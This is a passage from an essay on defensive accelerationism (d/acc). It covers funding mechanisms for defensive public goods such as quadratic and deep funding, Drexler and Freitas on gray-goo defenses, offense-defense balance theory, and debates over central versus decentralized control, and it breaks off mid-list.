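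Hanson has belonged to both circles. He was a regular on the Extropians list, and in November 2024 he joined Buterin and the economist Eli Dourado for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a half-hour discussion that ended a day of talks at Ethereum's developer conference. Buterin had already been promoting d/acc for a year, so the panel is evidence of whom its supporters associate with, not of where the idea came from.

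On this evidence, d/acc's idea of ordering technologies probably came from Drexler at second or third hand, and much of its attitude to central authority certainly came from the cypherpunks. Its similarity to Kurzweil's and More's replies to Joy may be coincidence, because people who distrust bans and like technology tend to arrive at those arguments on their own.

### Why defenses go unpaid

After a technology is chosen, someone still has to pay for it. Many defenses, such as early-warning systems for epidemics, are public goods. It is hard to exclude people who have not paid for them, and protecting one person does not leave less protection for others.

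Suppose a town of 10,000 people could set up such a system for $100,000, and that each resident would be $50 better off. The system is worth $500,000 to the town, five times its price. But a resident who contributes a dollar gets only a twentieth of a cent of the five dollars in benefit it buys, and will hear the warnings anyway if others pay. If everyone reasons like this, nobody builds the system. Now suppose a criminal could pay $100,000 for a program that lets him steal $150,000 while doing $400,000 of damage. He would gain $50,000, so somebody has a reason to write the program and sell it to him. The market therefore supplies the attack before the defense, even though the attack makes people poorer on the whole and the defense would make them richer.

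Kurzweil's confidence in the market is better founded for defenses that protect only the buyer, such as locks and antivirus programs, which sell well. Some protective technologies can also be funded by people who buy them for a second use. Buterin points out in *d/acc* that solar panels and batteries provide cheap power as well as independence from a vulnerable grid, and that low-cost medical imaging could both help treat the effects of infections and read signals from the brain. He gives these examples to show that the tools people need to survive are often the ones that help them thrive.

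Nielsen's greatest concern about Buterin's first essay was that it did not address technologies that are easy to make, ruinous and impossible to govern. But he also thought it left open the fundamental question of how to make safety and security relatively more profitable. Buterin had not said how markets should change. Nielsen gave a price on carbon as an example of the sort of change he meant, and he suggested a tax on harms done by AI. His best example was the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He believed the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He also doubted that an appeal to developers' values could solve this kind of problem.

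Buterin puts more faith in such appeals. He told 80,000 Hours that the people who build advanced technology are very far from maximizing profit, and that many of them want to save the world and especially want to be the ones who save it. A writer can therefore influence what they build without changing any law. He has a point, because volunteers maintain much of the world's most important software. But a project that people start because of their values may still lack the money to pay its staff ten years later.

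In his 2025 essay, Buterin gave two better answers to Nielsen's question. The first was legal liability. If an AI took over computers or laboratory equipment and used them to cause a catastrophe, the owners or operators would have to pay damages, so good security would save them money. The second was a new way to fund public goods. He acknowledged that d/acc especially needs this, because a company usually makes money by controlling something others want, and d/acc tries to leave nobody in control. He noted that the leading projects in vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and most other d/acc fields are proprietary, which he thinks damages public trust and turns a shared effort into a contest between companies.

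### Quadratic funding and deep funding

Buterin took two common objections to public-goods funding seriously. One is that governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed central planning. The other is that the money goes to whatever sounds good and to insiders skilled at asking for it. He wanted a mechanism that would treat projects neutrally, without a committee in charge.

His earlier attempt was quadratic funding, which he developed with Zoë Hitzig and the economist Glen Weyl. A sponsor sets up a matching fund, and members of the public give their own money to the projects they like. For each project, a program takes the square root of every gift, adds the roots together and squares the sum:

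total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. The matching fund pays the difference between this total and what people gave. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, so the project receives $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, the total is $100, and the fund adds nothing. When the fund is too small to pay every match in full, the organizers reduce all the matches in proportion.

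The rule favors broad support, and it also changes each donor's incentives. When 100 people have given $1 each, one more cent from any of them raises the total by about a dollar. In general, a small extra gift from donor *i* raises the total by S/√cᵢ times the size of the gift, where cᵢ is the donor's contribution and S is the sum of the square roots of all contributions. Self-interested donors will keep giving until the last dollar they give returns exactly a dollar of benefit to them. At that point, one more dollar of project funding is worth √cᵢ/S of a dollar to donor *i*. Those fractions add up to one across all donors, so the project grows until its last dollar produces exactly a dollar of benefit for the group, which economists call the efficient amount.

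The proof assumes that the matching fund is large enough and that every donor is a different person. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts collects the same $9,900 as 100 real supporters would, so organizers have to check identities. Buterin listed other weaknesses in *d/acc*. Quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest in which applicants spend their time campaigning. Donors support the applications they can see and overlook the obscure software underneath. The Ethereum-based network Optimism tried to avoid this by paying projects for work already done, on the advice of a smaller group of experts, but this made personal ties to the experts more important.

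Quadratic funding is also awkward for d/acc in particular, because it can favor defense only if somebody decides beforehand which projects qualify, and it was supposed to make that kind of gatekeeping unnecessary. Donors can reward a project they consider good but have no way to mark one as harmful. Buterin, who had advised the grant platform Gitcoin on its quadratic funding rounds, conceded in *My techno-optimism* that a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war. For Gitcoin's fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which let people pay to reduce a project's funding, but many users hated them. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it very hard to respond to harmful behavior.

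Deep funding is his later attempt. It starts from the observation that people are bad at judging value on a grand scale. In a well-known study, people said they would pay roughly $80 to save 2,000 birds, and gave about the same answer for 20,000 and for 200,000. Deep funding asks smaller questions:

1. The organizers draw up a dependency graph, which records for each project what other projects contributed to its success.
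2. Each juror receives a small random sample of comparisons, such as whether project A or project B was more valuable to project C, and by how much.
3. Anyone may enter an AI model that estimates the answers for the entire graph.
4. The organizers find the weighted combination of models that agrees best with the jurors.
5. That combination determines how the money divides at each branch of the graph.

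Suppose a sponsor awards $1,000 to a program for designing vaccines, and the combined models attribute 40 percent of the program's success to a library of genetic data. The library is then allotted $400. If a quarter of the library's success is attributed to a volunteer who maintains a file converter, the volunteer receives $100, leaving $300 for the library and $600 for the program. The volunteer receives the money without having to campaign for it, even if the sponsor has never heard of the converter.

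Jurors can think for a long time about each question because the models supply most of the answers. Buterin compares the models to an engine and the humans to a steering wheel. The method suits software best, since programs usually come with a list of the other programs they use, and nobody keeps such a list for an air filter or a vaccine trial. Somebody also has to pick the outcome at the top of the graph. Deep funding can divide the credit for a vaccine program once a sponsor has chosen to fund vaccines, but the sponsor needs another way to choose between vaccines and secure phones.

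### The money so far

Much of the early money for d/acc came from an unsolicited gift of cryptocurrency. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent Buterin about half of all their coins, and in 2021 the price soared. He gave a large share to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis. CryptoRelief returned $100 million to him the following year, and he used it for Balvi, which funds research on Covid and other airborne diseases and accepts only open-source projects. By late 2023 it had backed the vaccine developers RaDVaC and PopVax, the epidemic-detection project EPIWATCH, and work on cheap tests, masks and the causes of long Covid.

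Another part of the windfall, worth about $665 million, went to the Future of Life Institute, which two years later organized the open letter asking AI laboratories to pause. The institute, the best-known advocate of a pause, received more than six times as much of the windfall as the fund most closely associated with d/acc.

In 2024 Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator in London and San Francisco, started a program for founders of defensive companies. The incubator's cofounder Matt Clifford, who had helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. He defined it as "building better defensive technology", with no mention of decentralization. According to 80,000 Hours, founders received a stipend for 12 weeks of living expenses while they looked for partners and ideas, and the incubator got an option to invest $250,000 in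 each company. It then spent 12 more weeks helping them prepare for their first large investment round. A program like this can speed up defenses that somebody will buy, but the epidemic warning system in the example above would not attract an investor.

The Foresight Institute had been giving out money since the 1990s, mostly for progress in nanotechnology itself. It has awarded annual Feynman Prizes for advances in the field, and in 1996 it announced a Grand Prize of $250,000 for the first team to build both a robotic arm and a computing device at the nanometer scale. Twenty years later nobody had claimed it. Drexler had argued for building the defenses first, but the institute he founded offered its prizes for the field as a whole, as if the defenses would follow in the way Kurzweil expected. Foresight's more recent grants, which include work on computer security, cryptography and AI safety,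 are closer to what d/acc recommends.

Buterin remains the most important single donor. In January 2026 he announced he had set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on secure and open-source technology, including operating systems, chips and public health.

These sums are not a stable source of funding. In April 2026, Gitcoin's cofounder Owocki (2026) was still asking in *d/acc Ecosystem* for grant rounds devoted to defensive technology. He listed gaps in four areas: security software that millions of people rely on, research into better ways to govern, disease surveillance, and physical equipment such as local energy grids and communication networks. Physical equipment is especially hard for the cryptocurrency community to fund because its funding methods developed around software, and hardware needs much more capital. D/acc has no common budget,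 so any estimate of total spending depends on what one counts as d/acc.

### What counts as defensive

People disagree a good deal about which technologies should come first. In *d/acc*, Buterin complained that some projects had adopted the label while openly describing their focus as "OFFENSE", and that others promoted decentralized AI but paid too little attention to defense. He thought these decentralized AI projects might prevent one group from ruling everyone but would leave a world where attack is easy and people live in constant danger until a strongman offers to protect them.

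But Buterin has also helped broaden the label. The d/acc day at Devcon covered longevity and brain technology as well as security and disease, and his 2025 essay added tools for flourishing to the original chart of defenses. He was pleased that the day got people from very different fields interested in each other's work. A broad label helps build a coalition, but it gives funders less basis for rejecting proposals.

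Two of Owocki's five categories of defensive technology are for protecting collective decisions and democratic rights. They include quadratic voting, dispute resolution systems and free speech platforms. Gitcoin works on such mechanisms, so he has an interest in counting them as defense. His treatment of encryption is also inconsistent. He first lists it with vaccination and water purification among technologies that make everyone safer as they spread, then warns, more accurately, that it protects criminals as well as dissidents. The zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin recommends, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else, can likewise protect a voter's privacy or hide illegal payments.

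Nielsen expected from the start that defensive technologies would be hard to define. He noted that many nuclear powers have called their weapons defensive. Defining an offensive technology as one that a group can use to kill people doesn't help either, because a group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine, which nobody would call a weapon. He found it clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though he admitted that people who spread falsehoods often sincerely believe they are helping. Buterin had already answered the general worry, writing that freedom is also hard to define at the edges but people still find the concept useful. That is a fair defense of d/acc as a philosophy, but grantmakers constantly have to decide borderline cases.

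The vagueness may also explain some of d/acc's popularity. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, believed *My techno-optimism* might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of AI catastrophe had shared with approval. He asked Buterin about a cynic's explanation, that everyone liked the essay because it had not chosen a side. Buterin answered that the choice between faster and slower is only one dimension of policy, and that he could do more good by telling people who want to build things what to build. His answer works where builders can really choose between a protective project and a dangerous one, but it does not settle what to do about a technology that is both.

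One group of supporters systematically questions the d/acc label. The d/acc research group's *Introduction* to what it calls "critical d/acc" proposes to take the categories apart, on the premise that this will only strengthen the core insights. That premise shields d/acc from criticism, because it rules out in advance any result that could count against it.

Owocki's proposals for evaluating projects are more useful to a funder. He would ask what specific threat a project addresses, how likely and severe that threat is, whether the project also helps attackers, and whether ordinary people can afford and use it. Success is harder to measure, because the result of a good defense is an attack or epidemic that did not happen, and proving its worth may take decades. He therefore favors paying projects retroactively, once they have shown results, which rewards evidence over promises. But a team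 needs money to live on until then, and a defense against a catastrophe that has never happened may have no results to show until it is too late to fund it.

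## When defense can beat attack

Drexler designed his active shield for a catastrophe of this kind, one that had never happened and might leave no survivors. In *Engines of Creation* he described an automated defense whose nanomachines would act somewhat like white blood cells. They would patrol the environment, inspect what they met and disable dangerous replicators, whether these had been released by accident or on purpose. They would have to tell a hostile replicator from a bacterium, a grain of pollen or a harmless machine, and they would face designs that nobody had used before. Drexler therefore wanted the builders to run both sides of an arms race in the laboratory, inventing attacks and improving the shield until it reliably won.

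### What a ten-day lead is worth

The shield had to be in place beforehand because replicators grow exponentially. Suppose an attacker releases one replicator that doubles every day. Ten days later the defenders release one of their own, which doubles just as fast. On day *t* the attacker has 2^*t* machines and the defenders have 2^(*t* − 10), so the ratio between them is always

2^*t* / 2^(*t* − 10) = 2^10 = 1,024

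On day 10 there are 1,024 attacking machines and one defensive machine. On day 20 there are 1,048,576 attacking machines and 1,024 defensive ones. As long as both sides double daily, the attacker stays 1,024 times larger and the difference in numbers keeps growing. The defenders could draw level on day 10 with 1,024 machines in storage. If they had only one but could double their numbers twice a day, they would catch up on day 20, when each side would have about a million.

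Being outnumbered does not always mean losing, because a machine may be able to destroy another much faster than it can build a copy of itself. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, expressed this as a formula. Robert Freitas was a research scientist at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and his paper was the first attempt to put numbers on the gray goo scenario. Let *D* be the total mass of the defensive machines and *A* the total mass of the attacking ones. Let *t* be the time a defender needs to find and disable one attacker, and τ the time an attacker needs to copy itself. Defenders that never copy themselves can hold the attackers' numbers steady if

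*D* ≥ (*t* / τ) × *A*

If the machines are of equal size and the attackers copy themselves once a day, defenders outnumbered 1,024 to one could keep the attackers from increasing if each defender disabled one about every 84 seconds. That may be feasible when attackers are common. It is much harder at the start of an outbreak, when attackers are rare and defenders spend most of their time searching, so a large defending force is needed from the start.

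Freitas thought defenders had three advantages while the attackers were still multiplying. They could stockpile machines in advance. They could concentrate on fighting, whereas the attackers would have to copy themselves while hiding. And breaking a complicated machine takes less energy and skill than building one. A clever attacker would therefore multiply quietly and wait until it had large numbers before destroying anything. Freitas wrote that from then on, only the stockpile would keep its full value.

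### The heat of runaway replicators

In theory, replicators could destroy the biosphere even faster than Drexler had warned. Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to live off plants and animals would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. If food were always within reach, the descendants of one such machine could use up all the carbon in living things in a little over two hours.

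He then looked for physical limits that would slow the replicators down. Drifting on the wind from a single place, they would take about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut that to 40 minutes. The designs of the time required sulfur, and a shortage of it might make copying up to 41 times slower, though another design might need less. Neither limit offers much protection against a capable enemy.

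Heat was a stricter limit. Rearranging chemical bonds releases energy, about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery in the designs Freitas considered likely, and the Earth can lose that energy only by radiating it into space. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in which the replicators consume the remaining half of the biosphere, is therefore

time = *E* / (*kT*⁴ − *S*)

Here *E* is the heat that the last doubling releases, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, *kT*⁴ is the power the Earth radiates at that temperature, and *S* is the power it receives from the sun. The faster the replicators finish, the hotter the planet gets. If the warming stayed at about 4°C, they would need some 20 months. If the surface reached the boiling point of water, the last doubling would still take around 12 days. Replicators that kept copying every 100 seconds would give off enough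 heat to warm the surface by almost 20°C by the time they had converted a thousandth of one percent of living matter. Freitas concluded that satellites could spot a fast outbreak early, and that a slow one would leave time to respond.

This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. Drexler had calculated that machines using nearly reversible chemistry might in theory release a thousandth as much heat, which would shrink the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas replied that nobody had a design for such machines. That makes them unlikely among the first replicators but doesn't rule them out later.

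Some of Freitas's other scenarios left defenders less time. In one, replicators float in the air, feed on carbon dioxide and sunlight, and spread until they block out the sun. Instruments of the period could detect a 1 percent dimming of sunlight, but he estimated that the sky would be completely dark three and a half hours later. His remedy was a fleet of nonreplicating machines trailing fine nets, with 88 kilograms of them launched from each of a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. The sweep could still succeed, because the replicators would run short of sunlight and stop growing exponentially once the sky was dark. Better dust monitors might also detect the replicators much earlier. But defenders would have to build the fleet and distribute it among the sites before the attack.

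Freitas first recommended an immediate international moratorium on building machines that forage and replicate on their own, with an exception for computer simulations. He also recommended constant infrared satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface and a long-term research program on defenses. The most prominent technical case for putting defense first thus began with a ban, although a narrow one of the kind Kurzweil accepted.

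Readers on the Extropians list had doubts within days. The cypherpunk Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, was grateful for hard numbers in a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but he raised several concerns and did not think the paper had settled the matter. A reply to him, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, argued that nanotechnology would first give armies better jet fighters and cheap nuclear weapons in huge numbers, so humanity might blow itself up before gray goo became possible. It also described Freitas's battle strategies as not "twisted enough" for a real arms race. This is a fair criticism, because an analysis of physical limits can rule out some attacks but cannot be used to predict what an intelligent enemy will do within those limits.

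### A shield that attacks what it protects

Joy had already compared a faulty shield to an autoimmune disease, writing in *Wired* that "nothing could prevent" such a failure, and Freitas's calculations did not change his mind. Joy answered in late 2000 that a defense of this type was "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

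Freitas had avoided part of the danger by preferring defenders that cannot copy themselves. If such a shield were faulty, it would do limited damage and then run out of machines, whereas one that replicates could become a second outbreak. But his machines could still misidentify their targets, and he calculated that inspecting every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take around 10²¹ monitoring machines, together examining 10¹⁹ cells per second.

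Suppose the monitors wrongly destroyed one healthy cell in every trillion they examined, or ten million cells a second. Over a year they would destroy about 3 × 10¹⁴ cells, roughly as many as there are in three human bodies. Spread over all the world's plants and animals, the loss would be too small for anyone to notice. A consistent mistake would be much more dangerous. If the monitors misidentified one species of grass as a threat, every copy would make the same mistake about every blade. Joy's comparison to autoimmune disease is a good one, because such a disease also destroys one kind of tissue again and again, but "nothing could prevent it" goes too far. Builders could test the monitors on small areas, require several different designs to agree before any of them attacked, and keep a means of switching them all off, though an enemy would then try to seize the switch.

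By late 2003 Joy was saying people should do what they could to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas and Merkle took this as an admission that he had been wrong about defense. It may have been, but it also fits the restraint he had wanted all along, since holding back the bad guys gives the good guys a head start too.

### A separate balance in each field

Drexler and Joy argued about one decisive contest between replicators and a shield. Buterin considers many contests, each with its own balance between attack and defense, and would be content to improve the defenders' odds in each. His approach is closer to how political scientists study war than to Drexler's.

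In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the offense-defense balance by dividing what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory by what the defender spends to hold it. If it takes $3 of attacking forces to overcome $1 of defense, the balance is three to one in the defender's favor. Twenty years earlier Robert Jervis had explained why this balance matters even to countries that want peace. When attack is easier, a frightened country has reason to strike first, and each country's preparations frighten the others. Jervis added that if observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a country can protect itself without alarming its neighbors. He thought the world would be safest when defense is easier than attack and can be recognized as defense.

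D/acc needs both of Jervis's conditions. Funders can speed up defense only if they can recognize it, which can be hard. As Nielsen remarks, nuclear powers call their weapons defensive. Fixed barriers are easy to recognize as defensive because they cannot move, but Drexler's patrolling nanomachines would look much like an invasion to a rival country.

### Islands, mountains and the open steppe

Buterin's political reason to care about the balance is that free societies do best where defense is easy. His examples include Switzerland and Zomia, scholars' name for the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia, where many peoples lived for centuries beyond the reach of the lowland kingdoms. Montesquieu had already written in 1748 that islanders and mountain peoples keep their liberty more easily than people on plains, and he thought Asia's wide plains helped to explain its despotic empires. The Mongols,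 who conquered the largest continuous land empire in history, came from the open steppe.

English history suggests how this could work. Because the sea protected it, England could usually do without a large standing army in peacetime, so its kings lacked a tool that other monarchs used against their own subjects. But there are many exceptions. Japan is also an island country, yet the Tokugawa shoguns, who were hereditary military rulers, governed it for more than 250 years. Afghanistan's mountains have helped to exhaust successive invaders, but they haven't produced a free government. The Dutch Republic was among the freest places in seventeenth-century Europe despite being extremely flat, though its defenders could flood the fields.

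Easy defense protects whoever is already in charge from outsiders. It protects ordinary people only if they too can use it, including against their own rulers. Buterin recognized this problem in *d/acc*, where he wrote that he wants defense like Switzerland's and Zomia's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle helped a lord hold out against the king's army, but also against his own peasants. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) classifies technologies by whether they serve defense or offense and whether a small group can deploy them or only a large one. A castle serves defense, but peasants could not afford one. The terrain argument works for defensive technologies that a small group can deploy.

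James Scott, the political scientist who made Zomia famous, thought his account of the region stopped applying around the middle of the twentieth century, when roads, aircraft and radio let governments reach the hills. If technology can remove the protection that mountains gave, it might also create protection where there are no mountains, as Buterin hopes. But mountains protect only the people who live there, while a conqueror can buy the same body armor and solar panels as the villagers.

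### Whether one strong field can protect a weak one

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that one field favoring attackers "by itself isn't a failure condition", because fields that favor defenders can compensate. He said this had happened many times. Cannons favored attackers and made castles obsolete, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago.

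Cannons and castles both belong to physical warfare, so the example shows one kind of physical defense replacing another, not strength in one of his four fields making up for weakness in a different field. Secure computers would not stop a virus from spreading between people.

Two hypothetical attacks show when a strong defense in one field can make up for weak defenses in others. In the first, a terrorist can reach the same goal by any of four routes, three with a 1 percent chance of success and one with a 50 percent chance. The terrorist takes the fourth route, so better defenses on the other three change nothing. In the second, the terrorist has to steal a design from a computer, then manufacture the weapon, then carry it past guards. If the chances of success at these steps are 50 percent, 50 percent and 2 percent, the chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or half of one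 percent, so the strong defense at the last step makes up for the weak defenses at the first two.

Buterin's claim therefore holds only for attacks that cannot go around a well-defended field. When Joy warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", he in effect feared that technology was removing the steps where others could guard against an attack.

A defender can also compensate by making the losses bearable. A country that stores food and can repair its power grid may survive an attack it failed to stop. Countries have also lived for decades without a reliable defense against nuclear missiles, mainly because each side could destroy the other in return. Such deterrence has worked so far, but it relies on the threat of mass killing, the opposite of what Buterin wants to accelerate. It also fails against an enemy who cannot be identified or does not mind dying.

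### What happens when both sides invest more

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then researchers at Oxford, asked in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) how the balance changes as both sides put more into a conflict, rather than which side a technology favors. They built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favored the attacker at first and the defender later.

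In a ground invasion this happens because of the length of the border. If each side has a handful of soldiers, neither can do much. With somewhat larger armies, the attacker can concentrate on a gap that the defender lacks the troops to fill. With very large armies, the defender can man the entire border.

A simplified version of the software case makes the pattern easy to calculate. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and fixed it, so on average the number of usable flaws is

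100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When both sides search carelessly and *p* is 1 percent, the attacker has about one usable flaw. At 50 percent, the attacker has 25. At 99 percent, when both sides search almost perfectly, the attacker again has about one. Since one flaw may be enough to get in, the defender is not really safe until the search is even more thorough.

This result gives e/acc some support, because more technology for everyone can end up favoring defense. But things may get much worse before they get better, and an advance could leave people at the most dangerous point. Differential development can avoid that point. If defenders find 99 percent of flaws while attackers still find only 50 percent, an average of half a usable flaw remains. Freitas's plan to inspect every cell on Earth is an extreme case of filling every gap.

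The model assumes that the number of gaps is limited, that the defender can close each gap after finding it, and that both sides are equally good at looking. The first assumption fails if a developer keeps adding new code, because new code brings new flaws. The third fails if the attacker is more intelligent than the defender, because the attacker would find flaws that the defender would miss however long it searched.

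### Whether the balance changes at all

In online arguments about AI, one person often predicts that it will let anyone make a biological weapon, and another replies that it will produce a vaccine just as quickly. Some participants think both are wrong to expect a lasting advantage for either attack or defense, because attackers and defenders draw on the same science and adapt to each other. Weapons have gone from crossbows to guided missiles over the past six centuries, but estimates of the share of people who die in wars have gone up and down with no clear trend.

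The history of siege warfare supports this view up to a point. After cannons made tall stone walls useless, Italian engineers designed low, thick fortifications with angled bastions, and within a few decades sieges were long and difficult again. But the new designs came too late for Constantinople, where Ottoman guns had broken through thousand-year-old walls in 1453. A balance that recovers after fifty years can look stable over six centuries, even if those fifty years were disastrous for the people who lived through them.

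Deaths in war are also a poor measure of the balance. On the Western Front in the First World War, machine guns, trenches and barbed wire made defense very strong, and millions of soldiers died because generals kept attacking. Nuclear missiles are almost impossible to defend against, yet the nuclear powers have largely avoided fighting one another directly. The number of deaths depends on how easy attack is, how often people attack and how badly they misjudge their chances.

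The skeptics have a good argument against easy confidence on either side. If attackers adapt to every new defense, supporters of d/acc cannot count on permanent gains and would have to keep funding improvements. Their project would still be worthwhile, because protection during a dangerous decade is very valuable.

### What became of the nanotechnology forecasts

The argument over active shields was never tested. Joy had allowed 20 years for the breakthrough to assemblers, but it had not come by 2020. Kurzweil thought that replicators based on nanotechnology were probably more than two decades away. His forecast has held up so far, but it gave only an earliest likely date, about 2020, so it would hold even if replicators were centuries away. Joy also expected electronics built from single molecules to become "enormously lucrative" before 2010. They did not, and chipmakers kept improving silicon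 instead.

Scientists can nevertheless push single atoms into place with the tip of a microscope and fold strands of DNA into chosen shapes. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules that work as machines. None of these inventions can build whatever its owner wants atom by atom, or sustain itself on materials from its surroundings.

Perhaps the closest thing to a new kind of replicator is a small cluster of frog cells. In 2021 American researchers reported that these clusters, swimming in a dish, could push loose cells together into piles that grew into new swimming clusters. They were far more limited than the "omnivorous" bacteria that Drexler imagined, because the researchers had to supply the loose cells and the process stopped after a few rounds.

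Public debate moved on to the nanotechnology that companies were actually selling, mostly new materials and very small particles. According to *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* in The New Atlantis, the only point of nanotechnology policy on which broad consensus seemed to be forming was that someone should investigate how such particles affect health and the environment.

By 2004, Drexler had changed his view of the danger. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, he explained that early proposals had relied on small self-replicating machines because copying was a cheap way to increase production. He no longer thought such machines were necessary. A nanofactory could hold its tiny fabricating devices in place and supply them with prepared materials, much as an ordinary factory does with its tools. Such devices could not move around, feed themselves or evolve, so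 an accident in the factory could not become gray goo.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the risks, argued that nobody would accidentally build a replicator that could live in the wild, because it would have to combine five abilities in one very small package: moving about, protecting itself from chemicals and sunlight, carrying its own blueprints and computer, digesting whatever it found, and building copies. The group still thought someone might build one deliberately, and it worried about blackmailers and irresponsible hobbyists.

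Phoenix and Drexler called for a ban on "anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine", but they no longer considered such machines the main problem. They expected governments to invest in weapons that were easier to build and more useful in war, and they thought arms control was the right way to deal with those weapons. Freitas's critic had posted a similar warning to the Extropians list four years earlier.

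## Central control or decentralized defense

Arms control needs inspectors, and a shield like Drexler's needs somebody to decide what it may destroy. Whoever does these jobs has power over everyone else. Kurzweil was willing to leave much of that power with governments, whereas Buterin wants defenses that keep working even if the government is the threat.

### Police, regulators and privacy in 2000

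Most of the protections that Kurzweil listed in 2000 relied on a central authority. He wanted regulators to oversee the new technologies and police to use computer-assisted surveillance to watch for misuse. He also recommended the broadcast architecture, Ralph Merkle's design in which a replicator can copy itself only with codes from a "centralized secure server". He did not say who would run the server.

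Kurzweil knew that surveillance was controversial, and mentioned the disputes over Carnivore, the FBI's system for intercepting e-mail, and over giving the police a "trap door" into encrypted messages. He noted that intelligence agencies were already using software to pick out words in phone calls, and that many people were unaware of it. He called privacy a cherished right but thought people would have to balance it against protection from malicious uses of technology, though he left open where the balance should be.

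Some kinds of surveillance make people safer at the expense of their privacy, as the idea of a balance assumes, but a trap door can also make people less safe, because anyone who steals the key can use it. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took over the wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network and listened to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. Buterin thinks security and privacy often support each other. *My techno-optimism* argues that a more secure internet would give governments less reason to violate people's privacy in pursuit of hackers.

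Drexler's plan depended even more on who was in charge. He warned in *Engines of Creation* that a state with assemblers and advanced AI would no longer need its people and could discard them. He hoped democracies would reach the technology first and use their lead to build active shields. But these shields would belong to a government that had no rival and, by his own argument, might not need its citizens. Voters and courts would have to restrain it without the help of strikes, tax revolts or soldiers who refuse to shoot.

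Drexler's circle proposed inspection for everyday products. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a book by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes a system in which regulators examine experimental devices and release the safe ones as "approved products". Molecular factories could then make these products cheaply for everyone, so people would have little reason to break the safety rules. Inspection is gentler than policing, but it would give regulators a say over nearly everything people own.

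Some speakers at the Foresight Institute's own conferences doubted that one side's lead would bring safety. The physicist Mark Gubrud warned in a conference paper that unilateral "peace through strength" would lead toward the next world war. He wanted countries to share central control through an integrated international security system with arms control, inspections and limited armies. He admitted that this system would take unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if countries kept threatening one another.

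### Opponents of central control before d/acc

At least one of the futurists of 2000, Max More, opposed central control before Buterin argued for decentralization. In his reply for the Extropy Institute, More placed Joy in a "centuries-old procession of theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. He thought Joy should have been explicit about their methods, which included burning books and putting science under state control. He also believed that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian rule and still fail, though he left that argument for another article.

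But More's plan to keep open societies ahead assumed that the right countries would be the strongest. Buterin has questioned a similar assumption in e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology. In 2023, when American weapons were helping to defend Ukraine, he found it easy to see them as a force for good, but he asked whether supporting e/acc meant betting everything on the present and future morals of the American government. More's plan depends in much the same way on the morals of open societies.

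The futurist Jamais Cascio came closer to d/acc. In April 2000 he debated Joy, who wanted an international regime to control the dangerous technologies from the top down. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) describes the alternative he had offered Joy, which was to let everyone see how the new technologies work. Cascio argued that restrictions push research into secretive organizations that ignore the public interest. His examples were the National Security Agency, the company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Joy had called the new dangers "knowledge-enabled", and Cascio replied that the defenses were too. If the designs were public, millions of people could search them for flaws, as volunteers do with open-source software.

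Cascio illustrated this with air monitors. In early 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was upgrading its monitoring stations to detect certain germs that terrorists might release. The computing needed to analyze the samples limited the number of monitors and the variety of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, in a project he called "CivilDefense@Home". Any biologist could then download the results and start work on a countermeasure, while government laboratories did the same. He expected terrorists to take advantage of open information, but he thought they would get the technology anyway and that the defenders would greatly outnumber them.

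The comparison with software is the weakest part of his argument. A programmer who finds a flaw can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, but protecting people from a new virus may require developing a vaccine, testing it and producing billions of doses, while an attacker needs only one successful batch. Publishing a biological vulnerability could therefore help attackers before it helps defenders. Kurzweil and Joy feared this in 2005, when they condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza genome. Publishing air-monitoring data is much safer, because the readings give people earlier warning and are of little use to someone trying to make a germ.

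### Buterin's condition and its three parts

In *d/acc*, Buterin made independence from good rulers an explicit requirement. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He explained why d/acc has to be decentralized, defensive and in favor of acceleration by dropping each part in turn:

- Without defense, power may be spread widely only until a strongman takes over as protector. Nor is there a good answer if AIs come to overpower humans as a whole.
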